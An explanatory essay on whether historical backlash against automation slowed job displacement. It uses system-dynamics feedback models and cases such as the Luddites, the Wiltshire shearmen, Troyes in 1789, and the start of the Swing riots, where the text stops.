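# Historical backlash against automation and how far it slowed job displacement

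## Backlash as a balancing feedback, and how to measure its effect

A backlash against automation is resistance by people whose work a machine or computer program has taken over or threatens to take over. English cloth workers smashed machinery in the 1810s, and farm laborers smashed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, some American voters in places that lost factories to Chinese imports backed politicians who promised protection, and Hollywood writers and actors struck in 2023, partly over artificial intelligence (AI). Imports belong in this list because their immediate effect is also labor displacement, the loss of jobs or paid hours to a machine, a program or an import.

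A backlash that slows the change that provoked it is a balancing feedback. If it is strong and quick, it slows automation without anyone having to design a policy to do so, but if it is weak or late, automation proceeds at about the same pace however much people protest. How much job displacement these movements prevented is a narrower question than why they arose, and harder to answer.

How much backlash slows job displacement matters for the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, which holds that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the more familiar scenario of a sudden AI takeover and argues that the loss could become effectively irreversible. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for sharing the assumption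 that technological progress continues without interruption, and a strong backlash could interrupt it.

### Balancing and reinforcing loops

The term "balancing feedback" comes from system dynamics, a field the engineer Jay Forrester created at MIT in the 1950s to study how firms, cities and other complicated systems change over time. In a balancing loop, a change sets off a reaction that reduces the change. When a room cools below the thermostat's setting, for example, the thermostat turns on the furnace, which warms the room until it is close to the setting again. In a reinforcing loop, the reaction adds to the change, as when interest raises a bank balance and the larger balance earns more interest. Engineers call balancing loops negative feedback and reinforcing loops positive feedback, without implying that either is good or bad.

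In a simulation in *A Brief Visit to the Systems Zoo* (2009), a chapter of Donella Meadows's textbook *Thinking in Systems*, a room with the thermostat set to 18°C settles slightly below 18°C because heat leaks out while the furnace is running. On a cold enough night in a leaky house, heat escapes faster than the furnace can replace it, and the room cools even with the furnace at full power. Similarly, a thermostat that works well on a winter day fails if all the windows are open. In an essay on where to intervene in a system, Meadows drew the general lesson that what matters is the strength of a balancing loop relative to the impact it has to correct.

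For automation, the loop runs like this:

adoption → displacement → grievance → organized reaction → slower adoption

When employers adopt a machine, they need fewer workers. The people who lose their jobs, and those who expect to be next, resent it. They act together through strikes, riots, lawsuits or elections, which slows further adoption, so fewer people lose their jobs in the next round. Competition creates a reinforcing loop that speeds adoption, because a firm that automates can cut its prices, which pressures its rivals to automate too.

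### Where the loop can break

Adoption need not displace anybody, at least at first. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), which looks at online freelancing in Kenya, attributes part of the delay in AI's effect on employment to firms that move staff to other tasks when a machine takes over their old ones. Without layoffs there is less to protest about. (A freelancer whom clients hire by the task has no such cushion.)

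Displacement does not always lead workers to blame automation. Jobs can disappear through attrition, without dismissals, and workers who are dismissed may blame imports, immigrants or a bad manager. Forecasts of displacement seem to have little effect on their own. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave survey respondents predictions that transformative AI would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. Nearer dates made respondents slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but did not meaningfully change their support for government responses such as retraining.

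Backlash can also begin before job loss. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, argues against the view that politics begins only after technology has done its damage. Workers lose economic power well before any unemployment when an algorithm monitors their tasks or when their output competes on price with an automated alternative.

The gap between grievance and action is easier to measure. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among respondents who had read no political message beforehand, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they intended to sign a petition on Change.org, but only around 3% did. Of those who signed, 52% chose a petition that combined support for the technology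 with protection for workers, and 36%, or roughly 1% of the whole sample, chose one that stressed protection alone.

Three percent of a population is still a lot of people, equivalent to 6.8 million signatures in the United States according to Battiston and colleagues. But signing a petition takes a minute, which is a much smaller sacrifice than losing wages in a strike. The survey also predates most of the current reaction against AI, so its percentages come from a time of less public opposition.

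Governments can break the same link by force. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) cites a model of the trade-off between redistribution, regulation of automation, and repression. In that model, automation and repression are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more worthwhile, so a state that expects unrest over automation can repress it instead of slowing automation.

Even workers who organize may not ask for slower adoption. Parker (2022), in *Unions and the Political Economy of Automation*, contrasts dockworkers in Rotterdam, who struck to slow automation and protect their jobs, with resort workers in Las Vegas, whose union had authorization to strike but accepted retraining and advance notice of automation plans, without bans or job guarantees. Workers who do ask for slower adoption may lack leverage, the power to impose costs on those who decide whether to adopt. Competition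 among firms weakens that leverage. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a market in which automating is each firm's best choice whatever its rivals do, and no voluntary agreement among firms to hold back would be self-enforcing. In such a market, a union that wins over one employer would still have to deal with all the others.

This last link can even change sign. If employers respond to the cost of strikes by automating, the backlash speeds up displacement and the loop becomes reinforcing. American law allows employers to permanently replace workers in an economic strike with other workers, but the labor-law blog OnLabor describes it as ambiguous on whether they may permanently automate the strikers' jobs. Scholars disagree about how generally strikes lead to automation. *The robots strike back?*, which uses data on 14 European countries from 1992 to 2017, contrasts the claim that employers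 automate to weaken strikers with mounting evidence that automation thrives where labor relations are cooperative. It hypothesizes that the effect of strikes depends on a country's industrial relations institutions.

### Two illustrative models

The two models below help separate how strong a reaction is from how soon it comes. Their numbers are made up, and neither model describes a real industry.

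Suppose that without any reaction an industry would lose $D_0$ jobs a year, and that each job lost per year provokes a reaction that saves $g$ jobs per year. The number $g$ is the loop strength: how much displacement the reaction prevents for each unit of displacement that occurs. If the industry actually loses $D$ jobs a year, the reaction saves $gD$ of them, so

$$D = D_0 - gD, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad D = \frac{D_0}{1+g}.$$

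With $D_0$ = 10,000 and $g$ = 0.25, displacement falls to 8,000 jobs a year. The backlash saves 2,000 jobs, which is a quarter of the 8,000 still lost, not of the original 10,000, because people react to the jobs that are actually lost. A loop of this strength therefore prevents a fifth of the displacement. Preventing half would require $g$ = 1, and preventing nine-tenths would require $g$ = 9. No finite value of $g$ brings displacement to zero, because without job losses there would be no backlash to hold displacement down.

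That result assumes that the reaction stays in proportion to the losses, which may not have been true historically. *System Dynamics* (Sterman, 2002) notes that in complex systems effect is rarely proportional to cause. Workers may put up with small losses for years and then revolt. A law won in the revolt may stay on the books after the losses have ended, and a ban that employers obey does stop displacement. The formula therefore fits pressure that rises and falls with the losses better than it fits a law that outlasts the movement behind it.

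It also leaves out the lag between the start of displacement and the moment a reaction begins to slow it. *Systems Zoo* describes three sources of lag at a car dealership whose sales have jumped. The dealer averages five days of sales before she believes the trend is real, makes up only a third of the shortfall with each order, and then waits five days for the factory to deliver. Displaced workers go through comparable stages over a longer period. They have to see a pattern in scattered layoffs, then build a union or a coalition, then wait for a contract or a statute to take effect.

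In the second model, an industry with 100,000 jobs loses 10,000 every year, so the last job goes at the end of year 10. Suppose a reaction starts at the end of year 3, when 30,000 jobs have gone, and halves the rate of loss for four years. The industry then loses 20,000 jobs in those four years instead of 40,000. The remaining 50,000 take five more years to go at the old rate, so the last job goes at the end of year 12. If the same reaction starts in year 15, it changes nothing, because no jobs are left.

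The table adds some cases in between. A job-year is one job lasting one year, and the losses occur evenly throughout each year.

| Reaction starts at the end of | Last job goes at the end of | Job-years gained |
|---|---|---|
| (no reaction) | year 10 | 0 |
| year 3 | year 12 | 120,000 |
| year 8 | year 12 | 20,000 |
| year 9 | year 11 | 5,000 |
| year 15 | year 10 | 0 |

A backlash after three years and one after eight both delay an occupation's disappearance by two years, but the earlier one preserves six times as much employment. The date an occupation disappeared is therefore a poor measure of what its defenders achieved.

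Whether a lag is long depends on the speed of the change, as Meadows notes of delays in general. If this industry lost 50,000 jobs a year, it would have none left after two years, and a reaction in year 3 would be too late to save any, just as one in year 15 would be. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) similarly argues that the timing of an AI regulation matters as much as its content, because market dominance and infrastructure can set a course that is difficult or impossible to reverse.

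### Four outcomes to keep apart

People who say that a protest worked may mean any of four things.

- Adoption delayed. Employers install the machine later, or in fewer places, than they otherwise would have.
- Jobs kept against the counterfactual. More people hold jobs than would have held them without the backlash.
- Better terms or compensation. Displacement goes ahead, but the workers get severance, retraining, notice or a share of the gains.
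- Later political reform. The protest contributes to a change in the law, in voting rights or in welfare provision, sometimes decades afterward.

Delaying automation usually saves jobs, but either can happen without the other. A firm that delays while its rivals automate may lose its customers and close, in which case the delay saves no jobs there. A contract can also guarantee current staff their jobs while the machines are installed on schedule.

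Even the first outcome is hard to measure, as elevators show. Fortune (2024) reports that automatic elevators met roughly 50 years of resistance, including a 1945 strike that shut down New York City, before they became commonplace. Some of that wait would have happened without resistance, because landlords seldom tear out equipment that still runs. A strike that forces tenants to take the stairs also gives landlords a reason to want elevators that need no operator.

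Backlash often wins better terms for displaced workers. Lisa Kresge of the Berkeley Labor Center told Fortune that unions have historically secured new jobs, severance or retraining for members who lost work to new technology. These terms can matter a great deal to the people who get them, but they slow displacement only to the extent that they make it more expensive. An employer who owes each dismissed worker two years' wages has a reason to dismiss fewer. But the same payment can also persuade the union to consent, which lets the employer bring in the machine sooner.

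*What is Work For?* (2026), citing 2019 research by Gingrich, notes that income transfers and generous welfare did not appear to moderate the political backlash to earlier technological change. Estimates of the feedback's strength should therefore measure compensation and grievance separately, rather than assume that compensation weakens the feedback by reducing grievance.

Political reform is the outcome least closely tied to displacement. *Meeting the Coming Wave* sorts political responses to AI at work into categories including compensation, retraining, regulation and enablement, which means public investment, infrastructure and support for firms so that they adopt the technology faster. A parliament that takes up AI and jobs may therefore speed up adoption, and a count of bills or speeches would not show whether it had sped adoption up or slowed it down.

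### The counterfactual problem

The claim that a backlash delayed adoption or kept jobs compares what happened with an unobserved counterfactual in which there was no backlash. In the first model, an outsider sees 8,000 jobs lost each year but can't tell from that number how much effect the backlash had. If 10,000 would have been lost without it, the loop strength is 0.25. If 16,000 would have been lost, the loop strength is 1. If 8,000 would have been lost anyway, the protest had no effect.

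A riot is good evidence that people had a grievance and managed to act on it, but this covers only the first four stages of the loop. Showing whether employers then held back requires separate evidence, such as how many machines they bought and when.

The scale of a protest can be a misleading guide to its effect, because the worst losses tend to provoke the largest reactions. For example, two hypothetical industries, both with a loop strength of 0.25, would lose 40,000 and 4,000 jobs a year without resistance, but lose 32,000 and 3,200 with it. The first has ten times the reaction and ten times the losses, so someone comparing the two could conclude that protest destroys jobs, although it prevented a fifth of the displacement in both.

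Slow adoption after a protest has other possible causes. Early machines may break down, credit may become scarce, or labor may be cheap. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* notes that firms in low-wage settings hold back from automation where the gains do not cover the initial costs and risks. Jobs may also survive because new tasks appear for displaced workers. These explanations are easy to overlook when protesters have burned a mill. Sterman reviews research showing that people infer causes from closeness in time and space, and often stop looking once they have found one sufficient cause.

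The opposite error is to miss a real effect. An employer who expects a riot or a strike may never order the machine, so a count of protests shows zero in a place where the threat worked. The same problem arises with the thermostat. In one of the *Systems Zoo* simulations, the outside temperature falls well below freezing overnight, but the room temperature hardly changes because the furnace's output closely tracks the heat loss. Someone with only the indoor and outdoor readings would see no sign that the furnace was heating the room.

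Anticipation also biases comparisons between places that rioted and places that did not. If a riot in one village frightens farmers in the next, the quiet village no longer shows what happens without a backlash, so the comparison understates the effect. Relocation, the movement of production to places or firms where resistance is weaker, creates the opposite bias. If a manufacturer avoids a militant town and puts new machines in a peaceful one, resistance appears to have reduced automation even though the total number of machines has not changed. An employer who expects a strong union may also automate before it forms.

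Historians cannot count the machines that employers never ordered because of backlash, but leaving them out of an estimate treats their effect as zero. Sterman quotes Forrester's remark that zero is "probably the only value that is known to be wrong" for an omitted variable. Employers' letters, machine makers' order books and the dates when neighboring firms adopted the same machine can at least narrow the range of plausible estimates.

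## English cloth workers and the Luddites, 1802–1817

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817 in the name of Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never existed. They worked in stocking knitting in the East Midlands, wool finishing in Yorkshire, and cotton weaving in Lancashire and Cheshire. Wool finishers in Wiltshire had fought a similar campaign by 1802, and Lancashire weavers attacked power looms again in 1826. One of these campaigns seems to have kept machines out for more than a decade, but others hardly slowed their adoption.

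The Luddites' first attacks came during a slump. *Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006) recounts that Britain's economic war on Napoleon had provoked the United States into closing its ports to British ships, which cost Yorkshire and Lancashire a major market, and that poor harvests in 1810 and 1811 drove up food prices. The slump makes it harder to say what the Luddites achieved, because it also affected employers. Weak demand gave some a reason to put off buying machines, while others bought machines to cut costs.

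### The machines and the work they replaced

Woolen cloth came off the loom rough. Skilled finishers, called croppers in Yorkshire and shearmen in the West Country, raised the nap (the loose fibers on the surface) and then cut it level with heavy hand shears. The gig mill mechanized the raising by running the cloth against a revolving drum set with teasels (prickly seed heads). The shearing frame mechanized the cutting by moving the shears across the cloth. According to the website Songs from the Age of Steam, one early frame could do the work of four hand croppers. That figure is secondhand, but it fits Randall's judgment that the frames threatened to destroy the croppers' trade entirely.

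Croppers were few, well organized and well paid. Spartacus Educational's *Cloth Dressers* reproduces a hostile description of them, according to which an able cropper earned high wages but most were idle and dissolute. The description attributes the invention of gig mills and shearing frames partly to the losses that croppers' unreliability caused employers at busy times. If so, employers wanted the machines partly because croppers were hard to replace.

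The wide stocking frame posed a different sort of threat. Framework knitters in the East Midlands had long used it without dispute to make flat cloth for pantaloons and other goods. They normally knitted each stocking as a shaped tube, and the dispute began when hosiers, the merchants who controlled the trade, had stockings cut from the flat cloth and sewn up at the back. These "cut-ups" were cheap and, the knitters said, shoddy. They also took less skill to make, so the wide frame displaced skilled men largely by letting hosiers employ cheaper workers, including women and barely trained apprentices.

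The power loom wove cotton cloth by steam or water power and replaced weavers who worked hand looms at home. Edmund Cartwright invented one in about 1787, but it was unsuccessful. Randall dates the first economically viable version, for coarse calico, to around 1811.

### Two reasons to break a machine

Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, argued that many workers smashed machines, or burned their employer's wool, hayricks or barns, to pressure him into raising their pay. He called this "collective bargaining by riot" and held that these workers had no particular objection to the machines. Other workers wanted to get rid of labor-saving machines that were taking their work.

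Breaking frames suited the knitters because they worked in scattered villages and had no strike funds, so it was easier to stop work by disabling the frames than by enforcing a strike. Most hosiers also owned the frames and rented them to the knitters, so the hosiers bore the loss. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham reported that knitters were striking against one firm whose workers mostly owned their equipment. He thought destroying frames was perhaps the most effective way to put pressure on the firms that rented them out.

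By this account, the East Midlands Luddites were bargaining with employers, while the Yorkshire croppers were trying to stop the use of the machines. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, also argues that the early Midlands attacks were mainly a way to coerce employers, and cites the historian Matthew Roberts's view that they were among the last episodes of an older style of rural protest.

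In practice the two motives overlapped. The knitters wanted better prices, but they also wanted hosiers to stop making cut-ups on wide frames. The Wiltshire shearmen wanted machines gone, but Hobsbawm cites their rick-burning as an example of the methods of riotous bargaining. Even workers who objected to the machines themselves could be selective. In Lancashire in 1778–80, crowds spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer, which a family could use at home, and destroyed the larger ones, which suited only factories.

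The number of machines in use afterward is a good measure of whether the croppers succeeded if they broke shearing frames to keep their jobs, but a poor measure of whether the knitters did if they broke knitting frames to raise their pay.

### Wiltshire, where the machines stayed away

The Wiltshire campaign peaked in 1802. Over three months the shearmen destroyed mills and loads of cloth, burned the hayricks, barns and kennels of unpopular clothiers, and cut down their trees. The authorities never found the people responsible. According to Hobsbawm, small masters and the middlemen who finished cloth were known to sympathize with the shearmen.

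Horn (2005), in *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*, reports that gig mills did not return until after 1815. A petition of 1816 supports this. The petitioners recalled that during the war there had been "no giggs nor Frames at Trowbridge," a Wiltshire cloth town, but complained that the machines were now increasing daily. This implies a delay of about 13 years, long enough for a shearman in his forties to work most of his remaining career.

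Neighboring Gloucestershire offers a rough comparison for judging whether the shearmen's resistance delayed the machines in Wiltshire. *The Industrial Revolution*, a general economic history, notes that similar machines had been in use in Gloucestershire for some time when the trouble in Wiltshire began. The gig mill evidently worked on West of England cloth, and Gloucestershire clothiers faced the same war and sold similar goods, so neither a faulty machine nor a lack of wartime demand explains very well why Wiltshire clothiers had not adopted it.

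The petitioners of 1816 were complaining about machines, so they had a reason to exaggerate how few there had been before. Small masters also had reasons to dislike the gig mill, which cost money and strengthened their larger competitors. Hobsbawm points out that a new machine often pays for itself only after years of improvement, and that before then employers might welcome an excuse to wait. He concludes that nobody can determine how much of such a delay was due to the workers and how much to reluctant employers, although the workers took the initiative.

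### Parliament removes the legal defenses

The shearmen and croppers also had a legal argument. A mid-sixteenth-century statute from the reign of Edward VI prohibited gig mills, and the workers asked Parliament to enforce it. It was unclear whether the Tudor gig mill was the same machine as the modern one. A parliamentary committee reported on the woolen trade in 1806 and, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, concerned itself mainly with the quality of the cloth. Once its members believed that machines finished cloth at least as well as hand workers did, they saw no reason to enforce the old ban. The ban had never covered shearing frames, which were invented later.

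Parliament repealed the old woolen statutes in 1809, closing off the croppers' slower and more peaceful way to resist. Randall argues that the repeal also changed how they addressed their employers. Nottinghamshire knitters, who still believed that a royal charter protected their trade, wrote letters that mixed threats with appeals to fair-minded hosiers. The Yorkshire croppers had already lost their case and mostly wrote threats.

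### The East Midlands: quick concessions that did not last

On March 11, 1811, after a demonstration in Nottingham, a crowd broke fifty frames in the village of Arnold. On March 26 a meeting of hosiers condemned the violence but gave way, recommending that the whole trade pay the old prices for properly fashioned stockings. The agreement appears to have held through the summer, then broke down as trade worsened and hosiers used wide frames more.

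The knitters resumed their attacks in November, and the hosiers again moved their prices closer to what the knitters wanted. Some makers of black silk hose agreed to pay sixpence more a pair. The knitters published a notice of thanks that listed the firms that had signed, which implied that those firms' frames were now safe.

The hosiers who signed could not bind the ones who refused. A hosier who kept paying low rates could undersell those who had raised theirs, and enough hosiers did this that the attacks started again. In one week around the end of January 1812, Luddites destroyed nearly a hundred frames. *The AI Layoff Trap* describes the same weakness in voluntary agreements among firms to hold back from automating.

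The knitters then looked for an agreement that would bind every hosier. They petitioned Parliament for a law against fraudulent work, collecting over 10,000 signatures within days. A parliamentary committee examined their case, but the resulting bill lost most of its content before the House of Lords rejected it in July 1812.

Horn estimates that Luddites broke about 1,000 of 25,000 frames, or 4%, in the first wave. They broke a few hundred more in later waves, which ended in early 1817. He counts higher wages and a halt to cut-ups among the movement's successes but describes both as short-lived. Losing 4% of frames would barely affect output in a slump, when many knitters were already short of work. The damage worked as a threat to the other 96%, which Luddites had to renew every time the hosiers' resolve returned.

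### Yorkshire: small shops gave up their frames, large mills kept them

In Yorkshire, fear of violence seems to have slowed the adoption of shearing frames before anyone attacked them. The frames had been arriving in the district around Huddersfield since at least 1803, but employers took them up slowly, which Randall attributes at least partly to fear of retaliation. William Horsfall installed frames in his mill in 1807, and others, including William Cartwright, followed only from 1809.

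Yorkshire employers may instead have waited for a technical reason. William Hirst, a Leeds manufacturer, later claimed that Yorkshire cloth made before 1813 could not withstand finishing in a gig mill, although West of England cloth could. But Hirst also claimed to have been the first to make cloth that suited the frames, so he had an interest in saying that nobody had managed it before him. Horsfall and Cartwright bought their frames years before 1813 and then spent heavily to defend them, so they must have expected some return.

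The attacks started in February 1812. Groups of men with blackened faces broke into finishing shops at night, smashed the frames and left before soldiers arrived. One raid on a mill near Leeds took twenty minutes. James Brook, a master dresser (the owner of a finishing shop), had taken apart his recently bought frame out of fear, but the Luddites smashed it anyway and left his hand shears alone. By early April most of the small masters who had bought frames had dismantled or lost them.

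With only the large mills left to attack, a crowd of perhaps three hundred broke into one at Horbury on April 9 and did about £700 of damage. Three nights later another large party attacked Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, where he and a guard of soldiers were waiting behind stone barricades. The attackers failed to break down the doors and left two dying men behind. Later that month gunmen tried to kill Cartwright and then killed Horsfall. The small masters did not try to put their frames back, but the owners of the fortified mills kept theirs running.

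Randall points out that as long as the large mills used frames, small masters who finished cloth by hand had higher costs and would eventually have to buy frames or close. Driving the machines out of the small shops therefore did not return all of that work to hand croppers, because some of it would move to mills a few miles away.

The few surviving counts suggest that by 1817 the croppers had lost any gains they made in 1812. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) repeats figures that put the number of gig mills in Yorkshire at 5 in 1806 and 72 in 1817, and the number of machine-driven shears at 100 and 1,462. Of 3,378 croppers, 1,170 were out of work, 1,445 had only part-time work, and 763, fewer than a quarter, were fully employed.

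The number of mechanical shears grew from 100 to 1,462 in eleven years, an average of about 28% a year. With only a starting and a finishing count, nobody can tell whether growth paused in 1812 and 1813. If the attacks delayed growth by one full year at that average rate, there would have been about 1,870 mechanical shears in 1817 without them, around 400 more than there were. The delay would have mattered to the croppers who kept their jobs for the extra year, but most of the displacement would still have happened. Some of the 1,170 lost jobs were due to the depression that followed the war rather than to the machines.

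### Lancashire: too many looms to break

Luddism in Lancashire and Cheshire was more chaotic because it overlapped with food riots and radical politics. On April 14, 1812, a crowd in Stockport broke the windows of several weaving factories, then forced its way into one and destroyed the looms. On April 20 another crowd attacked Daniel Burton's factory at Middleton, where the defenders shot and killed five people. The rioters returned the next day and burned Burton's house. On April 24 rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam looms, causing a loss of more than £6,000.

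Burton's firm announced soon afterward that it would stop using its power looms, reportedly because its insurers would not cover the losses. This is one of the clearest recorded cases of an employer giving up a machine because of violence, and nearly the only one in the region. For Lancashire, Randall counts one factory destroyed, another out of use and no concessions on power looms.

The weavers turned to machine-breaking again in 1826, during another trade crisis. According to Horn, they attacked 21 factories and smashed 1,000 looms worth £30,000, which made this wave more extensive than the one in 1812. They had some sympathy from merchants and manufacturers in the Rossendale valley, who had passed resolutions against power looms some years earlier.

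The rioters of 1826 destroyed about 1,000 power looms, which the industry could probably replace quickly. Edward Baines, in his 1835 history of the British cotton industry, put the number of power looms in Britain at 2,400 in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and 55,500 in 1829. If the number grew at a constant percentage rate between 1820 and 1829, there were about 35,000 looms in 1826, so the rioters destroyed about 3% of the stock, or roughly two months' growth. Growth was probably slower in that crisis year, so replacement may have taken longer. The riots could also have frightened manufacturers out of ordering more looms, but the number nearly quadrupled between 1820 and 1829, so a long delay is unlikely.

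The business cycle partly explains why attacks on machines tended to come too late. According to Hobsbawm, employers usually brought in machines when trade was good and jobs were plentiful, so few people objected strongly enough to act. By the time hard times returned, the factories had recruited and trained new workers, and the old hand workers could only damage the machines from outside. Griffin notes that the main waves of machine-breaking coincided with economic crises, including those of 1811, 1816 and 1826.

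Earlier attacks, on machines that were still rare, may have slowed mechanization more. In the early 1790s a Manchester factory with 24 of Cartwright's power looms burned down after threats or attacks by hand weavers. Horn cites the economist Alessandro Nuvolari, who considers this fire the main reason that manufacturers took so long to adopt the power loom. Randall's account makes that doubtful, because the loom did not become economically viable until around 1811, which could also have deterred investors. Horn also reports that an attack in Leicester in 1787 appears to have discouraged mechanical spinning there for a generation. In both places the rioters attacked an early adopter whom other manufacturers had not yet copied.

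### Troops, trials and the death penalty

In 1812 the government sent an army against the Luddites, siding with the machine owners more firmly than it had in the past. When West Country weavers rioted over pay in 1726–27, ministers blamed local clothiers for provoking them, and Parliament approved a collective agreement that gave the weavers most of what they wanted.

Hobsbawm and Horn both put the force sent against the Luddites at 12,000 troops, more than Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. Randall gives about 7,000 around Manchester, 4,000 in the Midlands and nearly 2,000 in Yorkshire. He cites one estimate of 35,000 that includes local militia. Magistrates also used spies, made mass arrests and may have tortured suspects.

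Breaking a stocking frame already carried a sentence of up to 14 years' transportation to a penal colony under an act of 1788. A new act, which became law by early March 1812, made it a capital crime. The new act was useless for convicting people. The town clerk of Nottingham had warned the government that his informants would stop helping if their evidence could hang somebody. Courts tried the first Nottinghamshire cases under the older law because the offenses predated the new one, and they convicted five men and sentenced them all to transportation. But Randall thinks the threat of hanging, together with the extra troops, changed the mood in the region. Frame-breaking there nearly stopped for a time.

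Machine-breaking had largely ended in all three regions by the end of April 1812, mainly because the remaining targets were too well defended. Horn counts more than thirty Luddites hanged in 1812 and 1813, many of them after the mass trials of January 1813. The hangings may have discouraged a revival, but they came too late to have ended the attacks on the large mills, which had stopped nine months before the trials.

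This response kept organized resistance from slowing adoption. Yorkshire's mill owners did not need an agreement with the croppers because soldiers guarded the mills at night. Without the troops, other large mills might have done what Burton's firm did. That cannot be tested in England, but something close to that scenario happened in France.

### France, where the state did not protect the machines

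French machine-breaking peaked in 1789, during the French Revolution and a generation before the Luddites. In Normandy, crowds destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies between July and October, including nearly all the ones manufacturers had recently bought in Britain or copied from British models. Metalworkers and miners wrecked machinery around Saint-Étienne, a center of the arms trade.

Horn's best evidence comes from Troyes, a textile city southeast of Paris. In September 1789 rioters there murdered the mayor, whom posters had accused of favoring machines, and destroyed a few prototypes. The city's leaders banned mechanical spinning the next day, even though this would put at least 800 people out of work. Several leading firms dropped their plans to buy water-powered spinning machines. Manufacturers turned to linen and to weaving fine cotton cloth by hand from thread made elsewhere. In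 1791 hundreds of women spinners blocked another attempt to introduce jennies. Substantial investment in machinery did not resume until the Consulate, the government that Napoleon headed from 1799.

Horn argues that the difference came from what employers expected of the state. British manufacturers could count on troops and courts, and Parliament passed more than 60 acts against collective action by workers between 1793 and 1820. French manufacturers had seen crowds overthrow local governments and were not confident that anyone would defend their workshops. He believes this fear helps explain why French industry was about a generation behind Britain's by 1815.

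Other historians disagree. Charles Ballot concluded that workers' hostility was not a serious obstacle to machines in France, and Frank Manuel and several more recent historians take a similar view. France in the 1790s also had war, civil conflict and an economic collapse, any of which could have stopped investment. Horn himself blames the troubles of French manufacturers after 1799 on transport problems, shortages of raw materials and skilled labor, and above all the course of the war.

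The manufacturers of Troyes told the National Assembly that riots had deterred them from buying machines, but they were asking for money and so had a reason to stress losses that were not their fault. Their behavior is stronger evidence. The ban came one day after the riot, and firms changed what they made, which they did not need to do just to get a subsidy. A delay of around ten years that began with the riot is therefore plausible for Troyes. Horn's larger claim, that machine-breaking set back French industry as a whole, has much weaker support.

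### Did the work just move elsewhere?

When workers keep a machine out of one town, its owner may set it up in another. In the 1760s crowds in Lancashire destroyed the spinning jennies of their inventor, James Hargreaves, and he moved to Nottinghamshire. After a crowd burned Jacques Sauvade's metalworking shop in Saint-Étienne in 1789, he took his fork-making business to the Vosges in eastern France. Fork-making flourished there well into the nineteenth century but died out in Saint-Étienne, where the fork-makers had driven him away.

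Something similar may have happened to the woolen industry of southern England. Horn remarks that the West Country, where workers resisted machines most successfully, was rapidly losing ground to Yorkshire. If resistance caused the decline, the shearmen's 13 years look much less valuable, because the hand-finishing jobs survived in a shrinking industry.

The timing does not fit very well, at least for finishing machines. According to figures Thompson repeated, Yorkshire had only five gig mills in 1806, so they cannot explain much of its early advantage over Wiltshire. Yorkshire's own croppers were also resisting these machines. Resistance to spinning and weaving machines is a more plausible explanation. West Country crowds attacked almost every kind of woolen machinery in 1776, and Trowbridge had riots in 1785, in 1792 and between 1810 and 1813 over the flying shuttle, a device that lets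 a hand weaver work faster. Delays at those earlier stages of production could have raised the price of West Country cloth long before gig mills mattered. Yorkshire also had plentiful coal, which would have favored it once mills ran on steam, even without riots in Wiltshire.

East Anglia is a similar case, but the evidence is even thinner. Hobsbawm repeats a belief that fear of the Norwich weavers kept machines out of the city. But Norwich's main cloth trade, in worsteds (smooth fabrics made from long wool), moved to Yorkshire during the same period. Fuel was cheaper there, and the loss of trade would have left Norwich with few new machines even if no one had feared its weavers.

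### How long each campaign delayed the machines

The estimates below concern the adoption of machinery. No region has a series of employment figures from before, during and after its campaign, so the number of jobs saved is unknown.

| Place and machine | Likely delay | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wiltshire, gig mills and shearing frames | About 13 years | Fairly high that the machines were late; low on how much was due to the shearmen |
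| East Midlands, wide frames for cut-ups | Months at a time | Fairly high |
| Yorkshire, shearing frames | Possibly a few years before 1809; perhaps a year or more in small shops from 1812 | Low before 1809; moderate after |
| Lancashire, power looms | Months at most in 1812 and 1826 | Fairly high for 1826; moderate for 1812 |
| Troyes, mechanical spinning | About 10 years | Moderate |
| France as a whole | Unknown | Low |

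Better evidence could change the Yorkshire estimate the most. If order books or insurance records showed employers canceling frames between 1803 and 1809, it would mean the croppers achieved more by their reputation than by their attacks. Records of cloth spoiled in early gig mills would support Hirst instead.

Wiltshire is the strongest case in the English cloth trade of resistance slowing job displacement. The shearmen acted while the machines were still few, they had the sympathy of many small employers, and the authorities could not identify them. The croppers had similar skills and similar support from their neighbors, but by 1812 they faced mill owners who had already invested in machines and a government ready to garrison the mills. Hobsbawm thought that the farm laborers who broke threshing machines in 1830 were more successful than any of them.

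## The Swing riots of 1830–1832

The Swing riots were a wave of arson, wage demands and machine-breaking by farm laborers, mostly in southern and eastern England. They were named after "Captain Swing," a fictitious leader whose name was signed to threatening letters to farmers. Hobsbawm considered the rioters more successful than the Luddites because he believed the threshing machines they attacked did not return on anything like the old scale. Many farmers did stop using the machines after the riots. It is less clear how long they would have kept using them without the riots, because the machines had never been very profitable in the south.

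### Threshing by hand and by machine

Threshing knocks the grain loose from the harvested crop. Laborers did it with a flail, two sticks joined end to end, which they swung overhead to beat the crop on the barn floor. An average man threshed five or six bushels of wheat a day, and a farm's crop could keep men busy from October to March. The work was dusty and monotonous, but farms had little other work at that time of year. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) puts threshing at up to half of a rural laborer's winter income. It cites a Canterbury landowner whose parish had no threshing machines, and whose 23 barns gave at least fifteen men work until May.

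Andrew Meikle, a Scot from East Lothian, invented the first effective threshing machine in 1786. Rollers fed the crop into a fast-turning drum fitted with bars that beat out the grain. Most farmers drove the machine with horses walking in a circle, and some used water. According to Caprettini and Voth, horse-powered machines raised output per worker about fivefold and water-powered ones about tenfold.

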